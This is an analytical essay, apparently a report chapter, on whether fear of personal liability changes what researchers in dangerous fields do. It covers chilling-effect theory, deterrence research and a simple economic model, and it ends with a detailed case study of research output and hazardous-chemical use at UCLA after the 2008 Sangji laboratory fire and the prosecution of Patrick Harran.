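# Does Fear of Personal Liability Change What Researchers Do in Dangerous Fields?

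## What researchers can be held liable for, and how the effect is measured

Personal liability is legal responsibility that falls on a named individual rather than their employer, and it can lead to prison, a fine or damages. Researchers in dangerous fields have faced it for decades. Prosecutors in California charged a chemistry professor after a research assistant died of burns. Software companies have threatened to sue people who found flaws in their products, and the US government has required cryptographers to get licences before sending unpublished work abroad. Supporters of such rules expect researchers to take more care, while critics expect them to abandon useful work. Both can happen in the same laboratory, so it is useful to ask how large each effect is and what causes it.

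The effect of fear of liability is hard to measure because a project that someone drops out of fear leaves no paper, no grant application and usually no court file. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues noted in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, a 2017 study of people who look for security flaws in other companies' products, that the reasons can be hard to untangle "even for the researcher herself".

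Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity, such as a worthwhile experiment, because they fear legal consequences. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gave the first full account of it, focusing on free speech. Because courts make mistakes, people have some reason to avoid even acts they know are lawful, and vague laws or costly defences add to that reason. Ordinary deterrence stops unlawful activity, as when a professor abandons an illegal experiment. Economists speak of overdeterrence when the threat of liability leaves society worse off on balance.

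Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that fear of punishment is the main cause of chilling effects. Experiments suggest that people often do not know the law and seldom weigh risks against benefits in the way Schauer's account assumes, and Penney cites research that found the effect of deterrence to be "modest to negligible". Penney argues instead that people mostly conform to what they believe is the norm around them. However, much of the research Penney relies on concerns ordinary crime. A virologist whose workplace has a safety office probably knows more about the rules than the average offender does, so the finding may not fully apply to researchers.

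### What a researcher can lose

| Exposure | Who starts it | What it can cost | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor | Prison, a fine, a criminal record | The accused person, sometimes the employer too |
| Civil suit | Usually a private party | Damages, or a court order to stop | Whomever the plaintiff sues; an employer may pay for its staff |
| Licence violation | The licensing agency or a prosecutor | Fines, loss of the licence, prison for some deliberate breaches | Usually the institution that holds the licence, sometimes the individual |
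| Loss of funding or security clearance | A government agency or other funder | Grants, staff, access to secret work | Clearance: the person. Grants: the employer on paper, the laboratory in practice |
| Loss of honours | A learned society, university or prize committee | Fellowships, titles, reputation | The person |

Civil liability covers far more conduct than criminal liability, including breach of contract and plain carelessness. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists eight areas of US law that can put someone who tests computer systems at legal risk, including copyright, trade secrets and export control (rules requiring a licence to send certain goods or technical information abroad). It adds that the risk often comes from mundane details of a project rather than its novel part. Companies seldom go to the expense of suing a researcher,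 but one may occasionally sue to discourage others, even if it expects to lose.

Loss of funding, clearance or honours is a professional sanction, a penalty outside the courts. It belongs here because Schauer counted the withdrawal of a government benefit among the punishments that people fear, along with fines, prison and civil liability. It can do as much damage as a lawsuit. For *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*, Riddle (2026) visited the Harvard laboratory of Sean Eddy, whose federal funding the government had terminated the year before without needing a criminal charge. More than a dozen people had worked there, and Riddle found a row of vacant work stations. Eddy described the loss as a "10-year hit to a lab".

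Whether a penalty reaches the individual depends partly on the type of penalty. Nobody can serve a prison sentence or hold a clearance on an employee's behalf, but an employer or insurer can promise to pay a person's legal costs and damages, which is called indemnification. Two researchers who run the same experiment can therefore face quite different personal risks if one has a university that will cover these costs and the other works alone.

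### Four channels

A legal rule can change research in at least four ways, and only one of them is personal fear.

Liability can change what researchers do by making them fear a personal penalty, which is what the phrase "chilling effect" brings to mind. Researchers who fear a trial, a fine or a ruined career act to avoid it. Their fear can be out of proportion to the actual risk, and it can persist even when prosecutors bring no cases.

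Compliance cost is the time and money people spend obeying a rule, whether or not they fear punishment. Training, inspections, inventories and background checks take hours away from experiments. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, cite a survey in which scientists ranked "time and hassle factors" as the top barrier to a safer laboratory.

Researchers can also lose money or materials. A funder may withdraw, or a supplier may stop selling a reagent because its own liability has gone up, even if the researcher faces no legal risk. Galasso and Luo found the supplier pattern in industry, in earlier work that the laboratory paper describes. A sudden rise in suppliers' product liability disrupted supply chains and reduced investment in innovation further down them.

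The last channel is the employer, when a university or company refuses permission or attaches conditions that end the project. Park and Albert observe that institutions tend to be cautious even where an activity is common, probably legal and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, especially when the institution's lawyers know little about the field. An outsider sees only that the researcher stopped, though the researcher may have wanted to go ahead.

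The distinction matters because each channel calls for a different remedy. Indemnification, or a safe harbour (a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions from suits and prosecution), would reassure researchers who fear liability but would not reduce their paperwork. Simpler forms would lower compliance costs, but they would not restore a grant. For each field below, from chemistry to AI, the question is which channels the evidence can isolate, and often it cannot cleanly isolate any.

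### What people do when the risk rises

The mildest response is to take more care, with better equipment, closer supervision and another check before publication. This is what legislators usually want. Researchers can also move to safer topics, which keeps them productive but changes what the field learns. Some withhold results, temporarily or permanently. Others drop partners or avoid a source of funding. After a run of prosecutions in the United States, many scientists of Chinese descent there told surveyors they would avoid federal grants. Some researchers change field, employer or country, and a few go to court. Researchers can also conceal their work by publishing anonymously or keeping a finding out of the written record.

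One researcher can respond in several of these ways at once. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) describes an early-career computer scientist, called Blake, who works on online safety. In 2025 the US State Department announced a policy of excluding noncitizens who study misinformation or content moderation, and later extended it to deportation. Blake was about to look for a job in a field where international talks count towards hiring, but stayed home and, in Blake's words, "shifted the focus of my research". The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of people in the field, sued, and in August 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement of the policy, at least for now.

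Researchers' responses to the fear of liability differ greatly in how easy they are to observe. A lawsuit leaves a public file and extra care leaves training logs and purchase orders, but a withheld result leaves no record. Any history that relies on public records will therefore overrepresent researchers who went to court and underrepresent those who quietly gave up.

### What each kind of evidence can show

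Case histories use letters, court files and memoirs to reconstruct what happened to particular people, often including the order of events. If a scientist changed plans a week after a prosecutor's letter and told a colleague why, that is strong evidence about that scientist. But case histories can't show how common such reactions are, because cases become famous for being dramatic and nobody counts the researchers who did similar work and never heard from a lawyer. Opponents of legal reform in computer security made this complaint, which led Gamero-Garrido and colleagues to run a survey.

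Surveys can estimate what share of researchers change their work because of legal fears, but a representative sample is hard to get. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists. Of these, 158 opened the survey and 110 gave usable answers, or 8% of those invited. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the most frightened may have stayed away, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The questionnaire asked whether respondents had passed over a target because of legal concerns, and mixed that question in random order with four other possible reasons, such as lack of data or an unpopular product. Respondents were about one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. Some answers were inconsistent. Among people who said they had never feared legal action, a quarter agreed that legal concerns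 had made them avoid a target.

The wording of a question can also change what a survey measures. Matias reports a representative survey of US scientists from January 2026 in which 47% had reframed their work and 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project because they worried about negative consequences. Those consequences could include a lost grant or a visa problem as well as a lawsuit, so the figures cover more than personal liability. By contrast, *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, found that half had received at least one legal threat and most did not retract or change their work in response. I would not read this as proof that threats are harmless, and *Under Pressure* acknowledges that they can have a chilling effect.

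 People who receive a threat have, by then, already done the work. Anyone who backed off earlier had nothing to be threatened over.

Interviews are better at showing how researchers make the decision. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews in which 36 researchers in the US and UK described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades, and eight professionals who support such researchers described their experience. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes its data as "not comparable in a quantitative sense". Park and Thomas chose the researchers because they had faced legal risk, so the interviews cannot show how common that risk is, and memories of an incident from the 1990s will have changed.

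Counting what people do avoids relying on what they remember or admit. Penney studied Wikipedia use around the time of the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the National Security Agency, and in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes the result as "clear and compelling evidence" of a chilling effect. Studies of scientists usually count publications, but papers appear years after the decisions that led to them, and a total can hide a change of subject. Galasso and colleagues separate the rate of research (how much a laboratory publishes) from its direction (what it works on). A laboratory that swaps every risky project for a safe one may show no change in rate.

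A plain before-and-after count can also mislead because something else may have changed in the same year. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a similar group that the law did not affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories using a newly regulated chemical published 5.0 papers a year before the law and 4.5 after it, while computational laboratories in the same universities went from 4.0 to 3.8. The first group fell by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 0.3 papers a year, or 6% of the original 5.0.

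The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Analysts check whether they did so before the law. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If researchers in the comparison group also fear the law, the method understates the effect. The 0.3 also can't be used to identify which part of the law caused the change, because if prison terms and inspections begin on the same day, the method estimates only their combined effect.

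Galasso and colleagues compared 592 experimental and computational chemistry laboratories at the University of California from 2004 to 2017. After a fatal accident in 2008, the experimental laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year relative to the computational ones, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Even if the gap had been large, the study could not have identified its cause, because professors' sense of their own liability grew at about the same time as the university tightened its safety rules.

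In *Measuring the Chilling Effect*, Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015) isolated a chilling effect more cleanly, though in abortion care rather than laboratory research. They studied US state laws that ban late abortions, and looked at lawful abortions just before the cut-off, in weeks 16 to 20 of pregnancy. Without a chilling effect, the share of abortions in those weeks should have held steady or risen, as some women came earlier to avoid the ban. They compared each state with itself over time, controlling for public opinion and the number of providers, and found that the share fell by about 0.7 percentage points when a state adopted such a law.

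The result is based on only eight states that changed their laws. The share of abortions before week 16 also rose, so some women may have had abortions earlier than expected. It is also unclear whether the fall came from caution by patients, doctors, or hospitals that set their own earlier limits. Still, the design removes much of the burden of compliance from the measured effect, because the bans did not cover the abortions it studied. A similar study of science would track work just outside a rule, such as experiments on a harmless relative of a pathogen that the rule covers. That requires a sharp legal line and plenty of research on both sides of it, and small fields often have neither.

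## How a legal threat enters a researcher's choices

Comparing laboratories before and after a law can show that research fell, but predicting who will cut back, and by how much, requires an account of what researchers weigh when they decide how to work. Galasso and colleagues provide one by modeling a professor who runs a chemistry laboratory and divides effort between research and safety. Their mathematical model is simple enough to solve by hand, but it omits several features of legal threats that older work in law and economics covers.

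### Safety effort and research effort

The professor chooses r, the effort that goes into research, and s, the effort that goes into safety. Both run from 0 to 1. The benefit is

r − δ(1 − s)

Each unit of research gives the professor one unit of benefit, in publications, money and reputation. The term 1 − s is the risk that remains in the laboratory, and δ (delta) is the harm the professor believes they would suffer from an accident. This harm includes fines, damages and prison, but also lost reputation and distress at a colleague's injury, so δ is above zero even where no law applies. A threat of prosecution raises δ. Galasso and colleagues assume that δ stays below 1, because universities reward papers more than they reward safe laboratories.

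Effort costs

s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last. The final term contains ρ (rho), which lies between −1 and 1 and measures how far safety work gets in the way of research. If ρ is positive, training and paperwork take time away from experiments. Galasso and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which a fifth of scientists said that safety rules had hurt their productivity. But ρ could be negative, since a safer laboratory has fewer interruptions and may recruit more easily.

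The professor keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. A unit of research brings in 1 and costs r + ρs, so r = 1 − ρs. A unit of safety brings in δ and costs s + ρr, so s = δ − ρr. Putting the expression for r into the one for s gives s = δ − ρ + ρ²s, and solving gives

s = (δ − ρ)/(1 − ρ²)

r = (1 − ρδ)/(1 − ρ²)

The table works through some invented values. The last column is the benefit minus the cost of effort.

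| Interference (ρ) | Felt cost of an accident (δ) | Safety effort (s) | Research effort (r) | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.93 | −0.09 |

With ρ at 0.2, doubling δ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises safety effort from about 0.10 to 0.42 and lowers research effort from about 0.98 to 0.92. The fall in research effort is a fifth of the rise in safety effort because ρ is 0.2. When ρ is zero, safety effort equals δ and research effort does not change. Galasso and colleagues interpret their University of California result as a sign that ρ is small at the university.

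When δ is no larger than ρ, the professor makes no safety effort. With ρ at 0.5, raising δ from 0.3 to 0.4 would change nothing, so a mild threat can have no effect in a laboratory where safety work is very disruptive.

The professor in the model can't quit, but the net payoff shows when quitting would be better. In the fourth row of the table it is slightly below zero, so a professor who could leave the field for a payoff of zero would do so, and research would fall to zero instead of from 0.98 to 0.92. The exact point where the payoff turns negative depends on the invented numbers, but the same threat can slightly reduce the work of people who stay and end the work of people who were already close to leaving.

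### Fear and rules hit different laboratories

Galasso and colleagues write δ, the professor's expected loss from an accident, as pL, where p is the chance of an accident and L is the professor's loss if one happens. A new threat of prosecution raises L. Because p multiplies L, the same threat adds more to δ in a dangerous laboratory than in a safe one.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and L rises from 1 to 1.6. Safety effort rises from 0.31 to 0.63 in a laboratory where p is 0.5, and from 0.05 to 0.21 in one where p is 0.25. The rise in safety effort is twice as large in the more dangerous laboratory, and so is the fall in research effort.

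A uniform safety rule has the opposite pattern, reducing research more in the safer laboratory. If the university orders every laboratory to reach a safety level of 0.7, the safer one must rise from 0.05 and the dangerous one from 0.31. Research effort then drops by 0.13 in the safer laboratory and 0.08 in the dangerous one. In principle, one could therefore distinguish fear from the burden of compliance by checking whether the most or the least hazardous laboratories changed more.

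The test is weaker than it looks because safety rules are seldom uniform. After the fatal accident in 2008, the University of California required written procedures for roughly 1,000 chemicals, which also created the most paperwork for the laboratories that used the most hazardous materials. When fear of liability and new rules come at the same time, the model gives no clear prediction about which laboratories will change more.

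A professor can also lower p directly by choosing a safer project. If a rule fixes the safety level at s, moving from hazard p to a lower hazard p′ is worth it when (p − p′)L(1 − s) exceeds the cost of switching. Under the 0.7 rule, the gain from moving from 0.5 to 0.3 is 0.06 when L is 1 and about 0.10 when L is 1.6, so a professor whose switching cost was 0.08 would switch only at the higher liability. The most hazardous laboratories gain most from switching.

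### Certainty and severity

Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on how threats of punishment affect crime, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) likewise ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. The formula δ = pL doesn't fit these findings on crime in general, because it gives a doubled penalty the same effect as a doubled chance of punishment.

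Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing, and they help explain the pattern. Tougher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on killings. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts. California's law imposing very long sentences for a third serious offence reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two such convictions, but its cost probably far exceeded its benefit. The largest effect came from a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the threat of a short but nearly certain jail stay got people to pay.

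Nagin concludes that the first part of a prison sentence deters and that further years add little. Most professors have had no contact with the criminal courts, so introducing the possibility of prison may affect their choices a great deal, while raising the maximum sentence from two years to five may have almost no effect.

The certainty of punishment also depends on the probabilities that someone notices the breach, a prosecutor brings a charge, a court convicts, and the judge imposes a penalty. The evidence for deterrence comes almost entirely from the first of these, getting caught. According to Nagin, one reason getting caught deters people is that arrest brings shame and lost standing, whatever the sentence. Those consequences are probably serious for scientists, whose careers depend on reputation, so an investigation that ends without a conviction could still frighten a whole department.

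These studies concern street crime and fine defaulters, so their findings may not fully apply to researchers. Nagin describes how robbery rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, while crimes such as fraud were less affected. A missing licence or a poorly supervised experiment is more like fraud than robbery, since a police patrol would not have spotted it. Laboratory inspections and audits would have to provide the deterrence that visible police provide on the street.

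### Vague rules

The law often requires "reasonable" care, and nobody knows what that means until a court decides. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead people to take too little or too much care, even if they are indifferent to risk and courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

Here is their argument with invented numbers. An accident would do $1 million of harm. At an accident risk of 10%, removing one more percentage point of risk costs the professor $10,000 and saves $10,000 in expected harm, so 10% is the right level. The court will set the acceptable risk between 5% and 15%, with every point in that range equally likely.

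At a 10% risk of harm, the professor has a 50% chance of liability for an expected harm of $100,000, so the expected bill is $50,000. At 9%, the chance of liability falls to 40% and the expected harm to $90,000, so the expected bill is $36,000. Lowering the risk by that point costs $10,000 and saves the professor $14,000. It saves society only $10,000, because the rest of the professor's saving comes from a lower chance of being held liable. A sensible professor will therefore take too much care.

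If only one accident in five reaches a court, the extra care lowers the professor's expected bill from $10,000 to $7,200. That saves $2,800 but costs $10,000, so the professor will take too little care. In general, the professor takes too much care when F′(x)D(x) is larger than (1 − F(x))D′(x) at the right level of risk, where x is the accident risk, D(x) is the expected harm and F(x) is the chance of liability. The left side is the value of improving one's odds in court, and the right side reflects the chance of escaping liability.

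The main difficulty for the claim that vague rules chill research is that prosecutions of researchers are rare. If researchers judged the odds correctly, a vague rule would often leave them too careless. Overdeterrence then needs another cause, such as researchers overestimating the chance of prosecution or a penalty far greater than the harm done. Calfee and Craswell also show that people who dislike risk lean further towards excess care, and an individual with one career probably dislikes risk more than a large company with many projects does.

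The effect of a vague standard also depends on how the penalty is set. In their model, people can take too much care because someone who breaches the standard slightly pays for the entire harm. If that person paid only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed, vagueness would lead only to too little care. A criminal conviction is closer to the first case, since a slight breach does not leave a proportionally smaller criminal record.

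### Penalties a person cannot pay

Raising a fine beyond what a defendant owns gives them no further reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. That person has the same reason to be careful as someone who owes $30,000. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment proof. In the chemistry model, L and its effect on safety both stop rising at $30,000.

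Shavell distinguishes between taking too little care in an activity and engaging in it when one shouldn't. An electric company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. A negligence rule makes people pay only if they were careless, so even someone with modest assets has a strong reason to be careful. That reason is weaker under strict liability, which makes people pay for any accident they cause, because care only lowers the odds of owing damages they could not pay in full anyway.

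The obvious remedies have side effects. Compulsory insurance makes people pay the full expected cost of a risky activity through their premiums, but it can reduce care if the insurer can't see how careful they are. A minimum-wealth requirement keeps out some people who could have paid for the risk they create. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000, where requiring the owner to hold $2 million would exclude some responsible owners. A similar rule in science would favour large universities over small laboratories and people who work alone.

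Criminal penalties can deter people who could not pay damages, because prison takes as much liberty from a poor person as from a rich one. Shavell counts this as their advantage, though he notes that they are expensive for society to impose. The threat of losing a career works the same way. Few postdoctoral researchers could pay a million-dollar judgment, but all of them can lose the right to work in their field. Lawsuits also threaten more than money, since doctors whose insurance would pay the damages still change how they practise.

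### Benefits that go to other people

In the chemistry model, the professor's reward from research, r, is the same whether the work is worth that much to everyone else or a hundred times more. The difference between private reward and public value is central for a legislator, because researchers who gain little from a project may drop it over a small legal risk, even if it would be very valuable to the public.

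Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model a company considering a new drug or power plant that would benefit society more than it would benefit the company. In the model, courts sometimes mistakenly hold a company liable for omitting precautions that its safe design did not need. Some companies with safe designs therefore stay out of the market, and society loses the full value of what they would have made.

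They propose that a regulator assess the risk in advance, and that companies that follow its rules face less liability later. They find that a complete safe harbour is best if the activity is worth having even when people do it carelessly. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages without removing them. They suggest that some very beneficial drugs may belong in the first group, and cars and aircraft in the second.

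Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, found that US producers captured only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, about 2.2% according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. At that rate, a project worth $1 million to society brings its inventor $22,000, and an expected legal cost of $25,000 is enough to stop the project.

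That estimate covers businesses. University scientists are rewarded with salary, status and the pleasure of finding things out, so their share could be higher or lower. The harm from research can also fall mostly on other people. A virologist would gain little of the value of a new vaccine, which argues for lighter liability, but could pay for almost none of the damage from an escaped virus, which argues for heavier liability. The case for lighter liability is strongest for testing software for flaws, which rarely puts lives at risk, and weakest for experiments that could start an epidemic.

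### What the record should show

These arguments lead to predictions that the history of each field can support or contradict.

- Care should rise by more than research falls. In the chemistry model, a unit of extra safety effort removes only ρ units of research effort, so a large drop in output suggests that people quit, or that they lost money, materials or their employer's permission.
- If fear is the main cause, the most hazardous laboratories should change most. If uniform rules are the main cause, the change should be largest in laboratories that had little safety work before.
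- The arrest of a colleague or a new programme of inspections should matter more than a longer maximum sentence, and investigations that fail in court should still change behaviour.
- Where a rule is vague and people think enforcement is likely, researchers should give up lawful work close to the line. Some of them should return to it after a court or agency makes the line clear.
- Larger fines should have little effect on students and independent researchers who could not pay the old ones. If an employer's promise to cover all costs does not bring abandoned work back, money was probably not what people feared.
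- The first projects to go should be those that bring researchers little reward of their own, such as checking someone else's product for dangerous faults.

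## Taking more care: chemistry laboratories after the UCLA prosecution

The clearest record of researchers taking more care after a legal threat comes from academic chemistry at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where a fatal accident led to felony charges against a professor and an overhaul of the university's safety rules. Economists later measured the combined effect of the charges and the overhaul on research.

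### The fire and the charges

On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant in Patrick Harran's organic chemistry laboratory, was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air. The plunger came out and her clothes caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat. Burns covered almost half her body, and she died 18 days later.

The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that a university safety officer had inspected the laboratory two months before the fire and found people working without lab coats or eye protection. Harran asked to postpone the discussion until his group had moved to its permanent rooms, and the officer agreed. On the day of the fire, Sangji was repeating a reaction at three times the scale she had used before, with a 2-inch needle, although the chemical's maker recommends one at least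 a foot long. Harran told an investigator that Sangji had not received general safety training. UCLA had no rule requiring lab coats at the time.

California's workplace safety agency fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009. That December its investigator recommended charging Harran and the university with involuntary manslaughter. On 27 December 2011, prosecutors charged both with wilfully violating safety standards and so causing an employee's death. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. Between 2001 and 2011 the agency sent prosecutors 486 cases, mostly deaths at work, and 174 led to charges. Company owners and foremen had gone to jail, but no American professor had faced a felony charge over a worker's death.

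Neither case reached trial. In July 2012 prosecutors dropped the charges against the university after its regents accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, agreed to a long list of safety measures and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. In June 2014 Harran reached an agreement with prosecutors without pleading guilty. He had to teach summer chemistry courses to inner-city students, do 800 hours of community service in the university's hospitals and pay $10,000 to a burn centre (Los Angeles Times, 2018). A judge dismissed the case in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objection.

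Harran also lost an honour. In November 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) announced that it had elected him a fellow. Its spokesperson first defended the choice, saying that fellowship "doesn't reflect behavior or other issues", as the laboratory-safety website ILPI (2015) reported. Sangji's siblings then wrote to the society's president. According to Chemistry World's *Society reverses nomination of UCLA's Harran as fellow*, their letter said that Harran had been warned about safety lapses two months before the fire and had not corrected them. The society's chemistry section reviewed the nomination again and voted against it.

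Harran lost the fellowship seven years after the fire and 18 months after he had settled with prosecutors. UCLA paid for his legal defence but could not restore the fellowship. Neal Langerman, a safety consultant whom Galasso and colleagues quote, thought the decision would affect every scientist who hoped for national recognition, because a serious accident might now keep them from receiving the highest award of their career.

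### What UCLA changed

Within 30 days of the fire, UCLA inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in its chemistry department. In eleven laboratories, inspectors found cabinets of water-reactive chemicals directly under the emergency showers, a fault nobody had corrected in over a decade. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) reports that attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, and that inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012.

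The accident does not explain all of that growth. Until 2006 the classes drew fewer than 500 enrolments a year, and the jump to 3,327 came in the year before the fire, after a long period when the university had not regularly enforced attendance. The figures also count a student six times if they take six classes. The basic laboratory safety course, which about 7,400 people completed in 2012, is a better guide to the number of people reached. The inspection total includes return visits to laboratories that had failed the first time.

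Better evidence of care comes from the unannounced checks on protective clothing that UCLA began in autumn 2010. Inspectors recorded 7 lab-coat violations per 100 research groups that year, 1 per 100 in 2011 and fewer than 1 per 100 in 2012. Violations of the rules on gloves, shoes and eye protection also fell. Gibson ran the safety office whose work the paper assesses, and there are no unannounced checks from before the fire to compare with. Still, it is hard to see how laboratories could have put on protective clothing just for inspectors they weren't expecting.

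Most of the improvement came before prosecutors charged Harran in December 2011. Fear may have contributed, since manslaughter charges had been recommended two years earlier, but the new checks are the more direct explanation. Unlike the old inspections, they also had consequences. Before the fire, according to the state investigator's report, the safety office knew that people in almost all UCLA laboratories worked without lab coats and regarded it as "part of the culture". Afterwards, work had to stop if a laboratory did not correct an immediate danger on the spot. Serious faults led to a second inspection after 48 hours, and unresolved ones were reported to the department chair, the dean and a vice chancellor. A laboratory could be closed if it failed to correct a severe enough violation within 48 hours. This fits Nagin's finding that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment.

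The change took time. State inspectors returned in August 2009 and February 2010 and cited UCLA for 16 more violations, five of them serious. Gibson and colleagues report that researchers first met the new rules with "skepticism and resistance", partly because the safety staff knew little about their experiments. The safety office then began hiring people with research backgrounds, including several with doctorates in chemistry, to replace inspectors who left.

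Some of the extra safety came from researchers avoiding paperwork. Between 2010 and 2012, 85% to 95% of laboratories needed a second inspection after 30 days, often because they lacked a written procedure for each hazardous chemical they kept. Several researchers threw out chemicals they no longer used to avoid writing procedures for them. This made the laboratories somewhat safer, but it could have happened without any fear of personal liability.

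### Publications and dangerous chemicals

Galasso and colleagues asked whether all this slowed research. They compared 512 "wet" University of California laboratories, which do experiments, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation, and left out Harran's laboratory. The 3% gap between the two groups after 2008 amounts to 0.28 fewer papers a year for the wet laboratories, with a standard error of 0.49. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 papers a year (−14%) to a gain of about 0.7 (+8%).

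That range is wider than the phrase "no significant effect" suggests. Galasso and colleagues compare their estimate with a study in which laboratories that unexpectedly lost their equipment published about 15% less. The bottom of their range is a loss nearly that large. For UCLA alone, the estimate is almost exactly zero, but the margin is about two papers either way, and the average laboratory published fewer than eight a year. The data make a collapse in chemistry research very unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate loss.

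Galasso and colleagues also found no effect on research output at other American universities, and that estimate was much more precise. But laboratories there may have changed little after the prosecution. According to Physics Today's *Criminal charges brought after researcher dies* (2011), the journal *Nature* saw little evidence in December 2011 that researchers outside UCLA had changed their behaviour. If so, the result doesn't show whether taking more care reduces output.

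To see whether laboratories had changed what they worked on, Galasso and colleagues matched each UCLA paper to a database of the chemicals it mentions and to an international system of hazard labels. Wet laboratories as a whole did not move away from dangerous chemicals. The researchers then looked at the 42 wet laboratories whose heads stayed at UCLA from 2004 to 2017, and compared the 8 that had used dangerous chemicals most before the fire with the other 34.

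| Papers per year mentioning | Change after 2008 in the 8 most hazardous laboratories, relative to the other 34 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any chemicals (all papers) | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| Any dangerous chemical | −1.17 | 0.49 |
| Flammable chemicals | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| Acutely toxic chemicals | −0.30 | 0.39 |
| Explosive chemicals | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous chemicals new to UCLA | −0.63 | 0.25 |

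By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the declines in dangerous chemicals, flammable chemicals and dangerous chemicals new to UCLA meet that standard. In any given year, the chance that the 8 laboratories used a dangerous compound no UCLA laboratory had used before fell by 17 percentage points, about 40% of the average. Their use of safe compounds that were new to UCLA did not fall.

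Galasso and colleagues used a language model to compare the abstracts of each laboratory's papers with its work before 2009, and found that research topics hardly changed overall. But papers in which most of the chemicals were dangerous became more like the laboratory's earlier work, so the professors seem to have kept the hazardous experiments they knew and started fewer new ones. Such data cannot measure what science lost from experiments that were never started.

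The decline in flammable chemicals was largest in 2013 and 2014 and faded after 2015. Galasso told Chemical & Engineering News (2023) that the case suggests "there is scope for adaptation", and that laboratories can regain their earlier productivity even if new rules take a lot of effort at first. UCLA helped by simplifying its forms, paying for protective equipment and speeding up inspections.

These results rest on only 8 affected laboratories. A fall of 1.17 papers a year in each is about nine papers a year in total, so one or two professors who changed direction for unrelated reasons could account for much of it. Standard errors also tend to be too small when the affected group has so few laboratories. In addition, Galasso and colleagues picked the 8 because their earlier use of dangerous chemicals was high. Some of them probably had a few unusually hazardous years by chance and would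 have drifted back towards the average even without the accident. That could explain a fall, though not the recovery after 2015.

### Fear, rules and the death itself

Either fear or the new rules could explain the fall in dangerous chemicals among the most hazardous laboratories, since both affected those laboratories most. The timing does not distinguish between them either. In 2013 Harran was awaiting trial while the university was carrying out its 2012 settlement. By 2015 he had reached his agreement, and the forms had become simpler.

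Comparing campuses gives slightly better evidence of whether fear or new rules had more effect. News of the charges reached every campus on the same day, but the rules arrived at different times. At the University of California, Davis, training and inspections increased substantially only after the July 2012 settlement, which bound the whole university system. Galasso and colleagues found a small dip in wet laboratories' publications across the system between 2012 and 2015, which came several years later on the other campuses than at UCLA. The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than the fear, although the dip is not statistically significant at UCLA or elsewhere.

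The settlement also mixed personal and institutional liability. Prosecutors charged the regents, who agreed to new rules to end the case, and professors on campuses without an accident then had to follow those rules. Much of the law's effect on ordinary chemists therefore came through their employer, although the professor facing prison attracted more attention.

Safety officers at UCLA and Davis told Galasso and colleagues that many professors were "terrified" at first, and that some said it could have been their laboratory. Professors began to speculate about jail for Harran soon after the fire, almost three years before the charges. But a death nearby can frighten people even without the threat of prosecution. A professor who has just learned how quickly an accident with a syringe can kill someone has good reason to buy lab coats, and the fall in flammable chemicals in particular could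 reflect the memory of the fire as easily as fear of prosecution. The right comparison would be an accident at UCLA that led to no prosecution, but there isn't one.

### Prosecutions in other countries

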